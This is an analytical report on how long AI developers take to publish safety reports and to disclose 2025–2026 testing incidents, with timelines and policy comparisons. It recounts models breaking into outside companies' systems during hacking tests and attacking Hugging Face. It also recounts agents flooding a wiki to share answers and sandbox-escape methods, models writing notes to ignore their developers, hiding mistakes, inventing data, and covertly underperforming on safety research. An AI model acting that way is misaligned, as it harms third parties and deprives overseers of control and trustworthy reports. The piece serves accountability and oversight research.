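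Besides criticizing the delay, PauseAI argues that Google violated the spirit of Seoul commitment I and explicitly violated commitment VIII. In commitment I, companies agree to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". In commitment VIII, they agree to explain how outsiders such as governments are involved, "if at all".

The charge under commitment I is unproven. Google says it assessed the model before release, and a late report doesn't show otherwise. The commitment's phrase "as appropriate" also gives the company wide discretion. The charge under commitment VIII is stronger, because Google went months without saying whether governments had tested the model, even after reporters asked directly. But commitment VIII has no deadline either, so Google could argue that it complied when it answered TIME in August, five months after the model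 entered public use.

### Labels that move the start of the clock

Google first explained the missing card by saying it hadn't fully released the model. On 3 April 2025 its head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, told TechCrunch that Gemini 2.5 Pro was an "experimental" release. According to TIME's summary of her account, Google releases such models in a limited way, collects feedback and improves them, then publishes a model card at the production launch. But Google had already rolled the model out to all of its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions. In their letter, the lawmakers objected that calling a publicly accessible model "experimental" didn't remove the company's safety obligations.

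The model was labelled "preview" by the time the card appeared on 16 April. The card tied the technical report to general availability, which had not yet happened. The card was three weeks late if measured from the day the public could first use the model, but early if measured from Doshi's production launch.

Previews can last a long time. In October 2026 Google still called Gemini 3.1 Pro a preview, according to *Gemini 4 Argon is for cyber defenders only*, a post on the developer blog EveryDev.ai. Google DeepMind's index dates that model's card to 19 February 2026. Under the policy Doshi described, users would still have been waiting for a card more than seven months later. Google improved on 2025 by publishing the card while the model was still in preview.

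In the 2.5 Pro card, Google also said that it would publish a detailed technical report only "once per model family". Bankston worried that Google might therefore skip separate results for versions fine-tuned (trained further) for uses such as coding or cybersecurity. These versions can behave very differently from the original model.

In April 2025, OpenAI said it would not publish a technical safety report for GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model". The White House pledges give this position some support, since they cover only models more powerful than the existing frontier, and OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. But as Kahn and Nolan pointed out, OpenAI was promoting GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o had found certain risks, though below the level at which it would have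 considered the model unsafe to release. Without a report, outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level.

The label "frontier" is a poor guide to risk because it is relative. Google DeepMind, for example, defines frontier models as its "most powerful" ones. Under such a definition, a company can remove a model from the category by releasing a stronger one the same week, even though the weaker model is as dangerous as before.

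In autumn 2026 Google staged its releases differently. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September as "rolling out soon" (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Selected cybersecurity defenders got the model first (Kanchwala, 2026, *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*), and everyone else got access on 13 October. Defenders in Google's Fairwind programme also got Gemini 4 Carbon first, on 28 October. Google planned to use their feedback to adjust the model's guardrails before the wider release (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). Both models became generally available 13 days after they were announced.

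Argon's card could have been up to 13 days late counting from when the defenders got access, but it was on time counting from general access. The second count is fairer because most people couldn't use the model during those 13 days. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro's "experimental" label hadn't limited who could use it. Although the defenders needed to know about Argon's flaws earlier, a company can privately brief a small group, but not hundreds of millions of users.

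### Late testing or late writing?

A report may be late because the company released the model before it had finished testing, or because it was slow to publish the results. Bankston thought the missing results for Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested that Google hadn't finished its safety testing, "even now". He said Google might instead have finished but adopted a policy of withholding the results until all its users had the model.

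Unfinished testing is worse than late publication, because a company can't fix a flaw before release if nobody has looked for it yet. By Google's account, both happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google ran its internal tests before release but published the results late, and the UK institute's testing was itself late. For Deep Research, there is only OpenAI's word that it had done "rigorous safety testing".

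The length of a lag can't settle the matter. Dates for the tests themselves can, and companies rarely publish them. One outside tester recently did. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates of its tests for biological risks:

- 26 October: SecureBio gets access to the model.
- 30 October: it gives OpenAI its preliminary findings.
- 6 November: it receives updated versions that are candidates for launch.
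- 13 November: it delivers its final report to OpenAI.
- 17 November: OpenAI releases the model.
- 2 December: SecureBio publishes a summary and its technical report.

SecureBio published its account 15 days after release, but it had finished testing four days before release. It tested an early version of the model with the outer layer of biological filters switched off, to see whether the model would refuse dangerous requests by itself. The model rarely refused requests to help evade biosecurity screening, and did so less often than earlier models tested in the same way. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request on the test. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused all along, so the finding concerned a backup layer of protection. If SecureBio had started testing on 17 November, OpenAI would have been repairing that layer while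 the public was using the model.

Reports published soon after release can also rest on hurried tests. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the testing periods that companies and outside testers have published, up to April 2026. The table shows seven of its entries and adds the two Astra models. METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do without human help.

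| Model | Released | Outside tester | Stated period of access or testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About one week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
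| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | Three days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | SecureBio | 18 days from access to final report |

For comparison, under the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most types of severe risk and most testing methods. None of the stated testing periods reaches that. GPT-5's comes closest, since METR received its first version four weeks before release, but it isn't clear that METR kept its access throughout.

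miclchen compiled the list with an AI model and checked only some of the entries, and many companies never publish how long their testers had. The periods also aren't strictly comparable, because a tester with access to a model for a week may not have spent the whole week working on it. The figure of 20 business days is a rule of thumb. A tester rerunning an existing set of questions on a new version may need much less time, while one designing new experiments may need more.

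Apollo received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the launch, and a second two days later. It expected that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic was open about this in the system card, but the case shows that an entry under "external testing" can mean that the tester ran out of time. A rule that only required the card on release day would not have given Apollo more time, and might have left it with less if the company had cut testing short to finish the card. That risk is one reason some people would allow a short grace period.

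### Changes since 2025

Google's reporting has improved a great deal. In April 2025 it published a few pages, three weeks late. In November 2025 it published a separate document on severe risks, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). In October 2026 it had a card for Argon ready by the day of general release. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and has sections on resistance to jailbreaks and on independent outside testing. That report is dated only "October 2026", so it may have come out on release day or up to 18 days afterwards.

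OpenAI could already publish on time in April 2025, when it had a report for o3 and o4-mini ready at launch but declined to write one for GPT-4.1. It now covers more of its models. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as OpenAI's "new frontier model" and Sol as an efficient model for everyday work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers both, though OpenAI could have skipped Sol by the reasoning it used for GPT-4.1. OpenAI also published jailbreak and prompt-injection tests for an October update to two existing models in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

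xAI started from further back. The Future of Life Institute found no relevant model card for Grok 3 in July 2025, and Grok 4's card was weeks late. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April 2026, reports tests for malicious use and loss of control. It shows that xAI now writes safety reports for its main models, though the date alone doesn't show whether this one was on time.

Outside testing shows less sign of progress. Testers have had between three days and two and a half weeks of access in 2026, no longer than in 2025. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute's pre-release testing, so the institute was no better off than it had been with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

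Delays as long as those in 2025 would also matter more now, because companies replace their models faster. Google opened Carbon to the public on 10 November 2026 and released its next model, Neon, eight days later. If Carbon's first safety report had taken 22 days, it would have come out on 2 December, two weeks after Neon's release.

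## How quickly did companies disclose the testing incidents of 2026?

In spring and summer 2026, AI models in training or under test broke into outsiders' computer systems and wrote thousands of messages on their websites. None of this depended on a model's public release, so release dates can't show how quickly companies reported it. The useful dates are when the models acted, when someone at the company noticed, when the company told the people affected, and when the public found out. Enough of these dates are public to reconstruct three cases: the break-ins during Irregular's tests, the attack on Hugging Face, and the flood of posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki.

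Companies usually published within about a week of accepting that they had caused a break-in and that it was serious. Most of the delay came earlier, before anyone had noticed the break-in or before a warning had reached the people who could act on it. Google and OpenAI each kept quiet about a case they considered minor until reporters or researchers found out.

### Irregular's tests

Irregular measures models' hacking skills by having them attack fictional companies in a closed environment. In the 2026 incidents, a misconfiguration left the environment connected to the internet, and models from four developers broke into real organisations.

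Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July 2026, a week after it began looking for them. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began checking its own tests for similar incidents, eventually reviewing 141,006 runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it stopped all its cyber tests that same day and had identified the three incidents by 24 July. It notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July, although it had reached only two of them by the time it published its account. In the most serious incident, a Claude model got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, malicious software uploaded by a Claude model ran on 15 real systems.

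Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website during a test, and OpenAI (2026) published this on 4 August. The dates for Meta and Google come from press reports that Willison (2026), a programmer, collected on his blog. A Meta spokesperson confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had broken into another company's systems, after The Information reported it. Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems.

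| Company | When it happened | When the company learned | Public announcement | Lag from learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | From April | 24 July | 30 July | 6 days |
| OpenAI | May | 29 July | 4 August | 6 days |
| Meta | May | Late July | 5 August | About 5 to 9 days |
| Google | May | Late July | 18 September | About 49 to 53 days |

The ranges for Meta and Google are based on the assumption that Irregular told them between 27 July, when Irregular heard from Anthropic, and the end of the month. Constantin dates all the incidents to May, but Anthropic reports that its earliest incident happened in April.

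Three of the four companies made their announcements within six days of one another, so Google accounts for almost all of the seven weeks between the first announcement and the last.

Irregular says it told the developers in late July, but in Anthropic's case the developer told Irregular. Anthropic says that neither company knew of the misconfiguration until Anthropic's own review found it. So the vendor and the developers had all gone two or three months without noticing that models were online and attacking real targets. The two victims that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed either. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, the time before they learned of the incidents was many times longer than the delay in publishing, and a deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident would not have shortened it.

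OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face shortened the delay. Anthropic says the disclosure prompted its review, and without the review the break-ins might still be unknown. When one company discloses early, others learn what to search for in their own records.

Google had known about its incidents since July. It explained that it hadn't thought they warranted public disclosure, because Gemini did the companies no harm and ended each intrusion as soon as it determined that the target was real. That reflects well on Gemini, at least compared with the Claude model that carried on after recognising a real company, but it is a weaker reason for Google not to disclose the incidents. One of the three incidents that Anthropic published also involved a model that stopped once it realised the target was real, so Anthropic evidently used a different standard for disclosure. Google also relied on its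 own judgement that the intrusions had done no harm, even though the systems belonged to other companies.

In Google's defence, the public knew about the misconfiguration by early August, but not that Gemini was involved. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked Irregular on 7 August whether the problem had affected any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A spokesperson didn't say, replying that the investigation was ongoing and that there were "no current open issues". Irregular may have owed its clients confidentiality, but Google's role stayed hidden for another six weeks, and Google confirmed it only after The Wall Street Journal contacted it.

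### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills that OpenAI ran on its own systems, without Irregular's involvement. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says the attack didn't affect its own customers' data.

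The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees models passing messages to each other and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to similar activity in a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that models have taken over an internal software store, and shuts it down |
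| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Models break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI flags suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, and the two link their investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its first notice |
| 28–29 July | OpenAI adds updates, and Hugging Face publishes a detailed timeline |
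| 5 August | OpenAI presents its findings at Black Hat, a security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes the full report |

Hugging Face was the first to tell the public, on 16 July, but it didn't yet know whose models had attacked it, so it was not specifically alerting OpenAI. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's internal systems, and nothing yet tied it to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the models had saved elsewhere, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own break-in, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same attack.

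The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI staff hadn't realised their models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face's disclosure. OpenAI (2026) gave a more flattering impression in its first notice, writing that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That fairly describes the alert on 19 July, but Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the attack on its own systems, and OpenAI needed Hugging Face's evidence to establish what the models had done there.

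The notice came ten days after OpenAI's models first broke in and one day after OpenAI made the connection, which was very quick compared with the Irregular cases.

The lag is longer if measured from the early warnings. Models first got unauthorised internet access through the software store on 26 May, 56 days before the notice on 21 July. The attack hadn't yet happened in May, so this wasn't a 56-day delay in disclosing it, but it shows how long OpenAI had to prevent it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The leaders who handled the shutdown on 5 July didn't understand the significance of the messages between models, even though another team had seen such messages in May, and a company can hardly report promptly what its own incident managers don't know. OpenAI could have followed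 a strict rule to publish within a day of establishing responsibility and still failed to prevent the attack.

Neither the notice nor its July updates mentioned these missed warnings. They became public in August, so the date of the full report matters too.

OpenAI published its full report 36 days after the notice. By 24 July, AI executives were already calling for more detail, and OpenAI had promised a report but given no date, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face published its own technical timeline on 28 July, 29 days before OpenAI's report. OpenAI's job was harder in some ways, because it had to reconstruct months of activity inside its own network as well as the attack itself. It also had to coordinate with the security firm CrowdStrike, which checked its findings, and with the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the models' behaviour and published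 separately on 26 August.

In an update on 28 July, OpenAI explained that the more powerful of the two models, which the notice had called "pre-release", was a research prototype that it had never meant to release. It also disclosed that the models had used accounts at four other services. The early notice with dated corrections served outsiders better than a complete report after five weeks of silence would have, though parts of the notice were wrong or misleading.

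### The German wiki

On 24 May 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) began writing to DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. They used its pages to swap answers to research tasks they were supposed to do separately. They eventually left about 17,000 posts there and about 1,000 on other sites.

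A moderator noticed the posts in June and started deleting them. On 21 June, someone using OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the wiki as a person would, and the agents' edits stopped the next day. These details come from SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), which summarises the outside researchers' report. The visits are strong circumstantial evidence that someone at OpenAI knew about the wiki by late June, though they don't show how senior that person was.

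The researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, published their report on Friday 4 September. On Saturday, OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't publicly disclosed the episode. That was 104 days after the first successful edit and 76 days after the visits from San Francisco.

Reuters had the researchers' findings before publication, along with two anonymous sources. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* relays Reuters's account that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks and hid it while they dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. It also complained that Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it the findings in advance, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. Neither statement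 contradicts the claim that its leaders already knew. Gizmodo asked OpenAI whether it had known before Reuters sought comment, but had received no reply by the time it published. The claim about the leaders rests on two unnamed people, so it is less secure than the dates from the wiki's own edit history, but it is consistent with them.

OpenAI said it had treated the wiki as a research matter. "Historically, we have treated misalignment largely as a research question," it wrote, meaning that it reported such behaviour in system cards and similar publications. It had handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident because the models had compromised another company's infrastructure, but it saw the wiki as another example of behaviour it had already described in its research on coding agents and its safety notes for GPT-5.6.

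The distinction is real, and The Next Web agrees. Posting on a public wiki is much less serious than stealing credentials, and a company can't publish a separate announcement every time a model misbehaves. But a general description of such behaviour in a system card is no use to the moderator who spent June deleting posts and needed to know who was responsible and how to make it stop. OpenAI had classified the episode by the type of fault in the model, but for disclosure it mattered more that the episode affected someone outside the company.

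The wiki was also a warning, because the agents had used it to share methods for escaping their closed test environments. OpenAI's staff apparently visited the site 20 days before its models broke into Hugging Face. It's impossible to say whether disclosing the wiki would have prevented the attack, but more people inside and outside OpenAI would have been looking for agents communicating through channels they weren't supposed to use.

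### OpenAI's reporting process

On 16 September OpenAI published the rules it had promised after the wiki came to light. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe how they work. Any employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment. The safety and alignment teams review it and put it on one of three tracks:

| Track | Target for public disclosure |
| --- | --- |
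| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Longer, with no fixed target |

Six business days is a little over a week, and twelve is about two and a half weeks. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, and may delay details for security or legal reasons or to give others time to fix a flaw. If an employee thinks OpenAI should disclose a case and the reviewers disagree, the employee can take it to senior leadership. OpenAI says it favours transparency even when it isn't sure how significant a case is.

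This is a considerable improvement on having no deadlines. The rules also cover behaviour that harmed nobody, which OpenAI could previously have waited to disclose until the next system card. Letting any employee flag a case should help with the problem from May, when one team saw something that the people in charge of incidents didn't know about.

OpenAI's rules set no deadline for the slowest track. OpenAI says it will generally use that track for complex cases involving third parties, which are the cases outsiders most need to hear about quickly. The wiki incident involved a third party, so a similar case today would probably have no deadline, even though that incident prompted the rules. OpenAI disclosed two other incidents faster that summer, publishing the Irregular incident four business days after hearing of it and its part in the Hugging Face attack after one. A fixed target for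 the initial notice, with more time for the investigation, would have been consistent with that record.

Fried and Sabin don't specify whether the six or twelve days begin when an employee flags the case or when reviewers assign it to a track. If the count starts at assignment, a case could wait in the queue for a month and still meet the target.

If Reuters's sources are right, the appeal to senior leadership would not have helped in the wiki case, because the leaders themselves were keeping quiet. An employee would have needed someone outside the company to appeal to.

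### The first six cases

OpenAI published six reports along with the rules. The table gives the three cases whose dates can be established or estimated, with delays counted to 16 September.

| Case | When it happened | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting sites without asking the user | October 2025 and January 2026 | 320–350 days and 228–258 days |
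| Models in separate training tasks traded answers through OpenAI's internal software store | Probably from 12 May 2026 | 127 days |
| Models hid mistakes and invented missing data during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol | Probably before 21 July 2026 | 57 days or more |

The top row shows ranges because Fried and Sabin give only the months. The May date comes from the earliest message in the technical report on Hugging Face. Using that date assumes that the two documents describe the same message board. If they do, the case wasn't entirely new, since OpenAI had discussed the board in August. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol assumes that its training had ended by the time OpenAI named it in the Hugging Face notice.

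Fried and Sabin give no dates for the other three cases. In one, an unreleased relative of GPT-6 Astra wrote summaries for its own later use that included instructions to ignore its developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another, a model searched public code for other people's leaked access keys and then made up earnings figures when it couldn't find the real ones. In the last, a group of agents put a workbook on public hosting sites to share it, despite instructions to use only local files.

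These lags don't measure how long OpenAI knew about the incidents before disclosing them. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the reports as covering behaviour "we've observed in the last six months", but one upload dates from October 2025, eleven months earlier. Both can be true if OpenAI discovered the older uploads only later, perhaps while searching its records after the summer's incidents. In that case, the October upload went unnoticed for at least four and a half months, and OpenAI then took up to six months to disclose it. Otherwise, "six months" was loose wording and OpenAI had known for longer.

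The cases were published together on the same day as the rules, so they provide little evidence of how well the rules work. They do give an idea of how much faster OpenAI needed to disclose incidents. The October upload became public after at least 228 weekdays, compared with a target of 6 or 12, although most of that time may have passed before anyone at OpenAI knew about the upload.

### Can anyone check the targets?

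A fairer test is a case that OpenAI disclosed after the rules took effect. On 4 November, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra did worse work, without admitting it, when told that a task was safety research. The report came 62 days (44 weekdays) after Astra's release, far longer than either target allows.

The publication date alone can't show whether OpenAI met its target, because that depends on when an employee flagged the behaviour and which track reviewers chose. The release date is not a reliable starting point, since staff may have noticed the behaviour weeks later. Confirming it also meant running matched tasks under different descriptions, which could reasonably count as a larger investigation.

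Other cases became public because outsiders found them. In mid-September Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx reported that in May OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language. In early October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said that it had investigated its own sites and found edits by OpenAI's agents, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and heavy traffic. The edits appear to have begun on 12 May, almost five months earlier. Both cases affected third parties and would presumably belong on the track without a deadline, so OpenAI could have handled them slowly without breaking its new rules.

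OpenAI had said on 5 September that it was still notifying parties its models had affected in less significant ways. That is a partial defence, because companies normally tell victims first, but it is less persuasive when months have passed and the victim has had to investigate for itself.

There may also be too many cases to report individually. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Many of these are probably trivial, or repetitions of the same behaviour across thousands of runs. Six published reports could therefore cover nearly everything important or only a tiny part of it, and readers couldn't tell which from the reports alone. A six-day target applies only after reviewers have decided that a case deserves disclosure, so with this many incidents, the decision about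 what to leave out probably matters more than the deadline.

### How other companies handle disclosure

Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no common framework with explicit standards for disclosure, and the companies' behaviour in 2026 supports his claim.

Anthropic disclosed its incidents quickly, but its July post set no deadline for reporting future ones. It promised to release an edited transcript of one incident within a week and said it was discussing an independent review with METR. METR's review of OpenAI's models appeared 36 days after OpenAI's first notice. After 32 days, Anthropic's independent review was still being planned, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A review can take as long as it needs, but in the meantime readers had only Anthropic's own account.

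Anthropic has also left out the names of those affected. On 9 October it described further activity by its agents on other people's websites but didn't name the sites. The New York Times learned from two sources that the agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. All were incomplete, and the department didn't process them. Withholding a victim's name is often right, since a company that has just suffered a break-in may not want to attract more attackers. That reason is weaker for a government website that anyone can visit. The public also has an interest in knowing that AI agents have been filling in official forms.

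Google seems to use harm as its threshold for disclosure and to make that judgment itself. Both Google and Meta confirmed their incidents to reporters who were already asking about them. If either company has internal deadlines for disclosure, they didn't lead to an announcement before reporters asked.

For comparison, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed an incident of its own a week after detecting it. Between 25 and 28 July, models it was testing went beyond the limits of the exercise and took actions against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute noticed on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. It told OpenAI on 3 August and published on 4 August. In its technical paper, the institute reported 19 such instances in 122 attempts, two by OpenAI's model and most of the others by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and acknowledged that it had deliberately given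 the models internet access. OpenAI published its own account of its two instances on 4 August, a day after hearing about them.

The institute had some advantages: its incident was short, it had good logs and, by its own account, the attempted attacks had failed. But it published a detailed and embarrassing paper in seven days. OpenAI's new rules would allow 12 business days for a minor investigation and set no deadline for one that involved third parties on the internet.

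## Why are companies slow to publish, and which reasons hold up?

The UK institute published an embarrassing result about its own testing within a week, so fast publication is possible. Companies that take longer could cite tight release schedules and too few safety staff, fear of lawsuits, trade secrets, unfinished investigations, contracts with outside evaluators, confusion about which rules apply to a finding, or security. Some of these reasons are documented, meaning a company or evaluator has stated them or written them into a policy. Others are only inferences from what a company stands to gain.

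AI companies can benefit from staying silent, even though a well-known economic argument implies that companies gain nothing by it. The reasons the argument fails for AI companies explain much of the delay.

### Why silence should fail

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that sellers who can prove how good their products are will mostly do so even if no law requires it. Buyers treat silence as bad news, so any seller with better news than buyers assume has a reason to disclose it. Economists call this "unravelling".

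Suppose five firms sell similar chatbots, and each has run the same red-teaming test on its own. The chatbots fail on 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the harmful prompts. Buyers know these five results but not which firm got which. If no firm publishes, buyers assume that each chatbot has the average failure rate, 30%. The firms at 10% and 20% publish because they did better than that. Buyers then assume that the other three chatbots fail on 40% of the prompts, their new average, so the firm at 30% publishes next, and the process repeats.

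| Results of the firms still silent | Rate buyers assume for each | Who publishes next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% | 30% | The firms at 10% and 20% |
| 30%, 40%, 50% | 40% | The firm at 30% |
| 40%, 50% | 45% | The firm at 40% |
| 50% | 50% | Nobody |

Only the worst firm stays silent, and buyers can work out its result anyway. A law requiring publication would add nothing.

AI companies haven't behaved like this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers out of 100 on their openness about data, computing, testing and use. In theory, IBM's score of 95 should have pushed its competitors to reveal more, but the average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the drop may come from new indicators and newly added companies, but there is no sign that competitors are revealing more in response.

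### Where the theory breaks down

Buyers may not know that a test exists. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling stops partway if a silent firm might simply have nothing to disclose. Suppose each firm has a 50% chance of having run the test, and buyers can't tell which firms did. Out of every ten firms, five haven't tested and have an average failure rate of 30%, and two have tested and found rates of 40% and 50%. If those seven stay silent, a buyer who works out the odds will expect a silent firm to have a failure rate of (5 × 30 + 2 × 45) ÷ 7, or about 34%. A firm that knows its rate is 30% still gains by publishing, but the firms at 40% and 50% look better if they stay silent, the second by about 16 points.

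Outsiders may not know which tests a company has run. The Astra card doesn't list every test OpenAI ran, and outsiders learned of Meta's chatbot tests only through a lawsuit. The problem is worse for open-ended red-teaming than for standard evaluations, because a buyer can ask for a company's score on a well-known evaluation but wouldn't know to ask about a particular jailbreak that one employee found.

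The theory also holds only if buyers believe what firms publish. As Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, firms in models of voluntary disclosure can stay silent but cannot lie, for instance because an auditor certifies their figures. AI companies mostly certify their own figures. Even honest figures may be impossible to compare. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) criticizes jailbreak studies for using different prompts, attacks, scoring rules and definitions of harm, which makes their success rates hard to compare. If one of the five firms can report 10% by choosing an easy test, buyers will discount every published figure, including the honest 10%, so the best firm gains less by publishing.

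Buyers and journalists may also punish candour. Suppose the bad headlines from publishing any failure rate hurt a firm as much as 12 extra percentage points of failures would. The firms at 10% and 20% still publish. But if the firm at 30% stays silent, people assume its rate is 40%, so publishing would improve its apparent rate by only 10 points, less than the 12 points of harm from the headlines. Three of the five firms now stay silent, including the one at 30%, whose result is ordinary.

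The evidence that candour hurts companies is mixed. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive later called the presentation "fear-based marketing", but a competitor's criticism doesn't show that customers agreed. OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability, two days before releasing it. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), both companies were then trying to reassure governments about risk while persuading investors that their businesses were sound. OpenAI evidently thought the admission wouldn't do it too much harm. It may have helped that a "critical" rating also makes a model look powerful, which a high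 rate of data leaks would not.

The usual models predict that firms publish good news and hide bad news. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), which generalises those models, uncertainty about a firm's disclosure costs can lead it to publish bad news systematically. Unflattering results in a system card are therefore weak evidence that the company has published everything.

### Release schedules and scarce staff

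The people who red-team a model just before release may also have to confirm the findings, help fix them, write them up and remove anything that would help an attacker. AI has added to this work. A model can now report software flaws very quickly, but people still have to reproduce each flaw, judge whether anyone could exploit it and decide who may see the details, according to *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026). Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer reviews every flaw that an automated system finds in other organisations' software before OpenAI reports it.

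Lack of time is a documented problem for outside evaluators. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 partly because the experiments would have taken too long. The claim that the companies' own staff lack time is mostly an inference, though a plausible one when Google was releasing new models eight days apart.

Staffing is probably not the main obstacle, since the richest companies are not the most open. In the Transparency Index, IBM and two much smaller companies, Writer and AI21 Labs, averaged 78, while a middle group that included Google, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 36. Wan and colleagues concluded that the scores mostly reflect how highly a company prioritizes transparency. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the larger companies, because the index covers much more than red-teaming and doesn't measure speed, and a company with a more dangerous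 model has more to check before it publishes. Even so, Google very likely had enough staff to finish a short model card in March 2025.

A company sets its own release date, so if the safety report isn't ready, it can hold the model back or hire more people to write the report. A staff shortage can excuse a few days' delay after an unexpected finding, but not a delay the company could foresee when it planned the launch.

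### Fear of lawsuits

Few documents help a plaintiff's lawyer more than one showing that engineers rated a flaw "high" and managers released the product anyway. A company's lawyers might reasonably prefer that such a document never exist, or at least that it stay unpublished while a claim is likely.

Fear of liability is a largely inferred motive for delay. OpenAI's September 2026 rules allow it to delay details for legal reasons. But OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation of the wiki incident, and no company has admitted that fear of liability caused any of the delays in 2025 and 2026.

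Withholding findings also protects a company poorly. Meta's unpublished chatbot tests came out in court anyway, and a New Mexico jury later found against the company for hiding harms on its social media platforms. A company that warns its users early gives them a chance to avoid the harm and can later say it warned them. Lawyers may still advise silence, because publication brings criticism now while a lawsuit may never come.

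Fear of lawsuits is a weak justification for delaying publication, even if delay is the best legal strategy. The people who might sue are the people the flaw might hurt, and a company can't reasonably tell them that it kept quiet so they wouldn't find out they had a claim. Legal advice may justify careful wording or leaving out an admission of fault, but not leaving out the failure rate.

### Trade secrets and rivals

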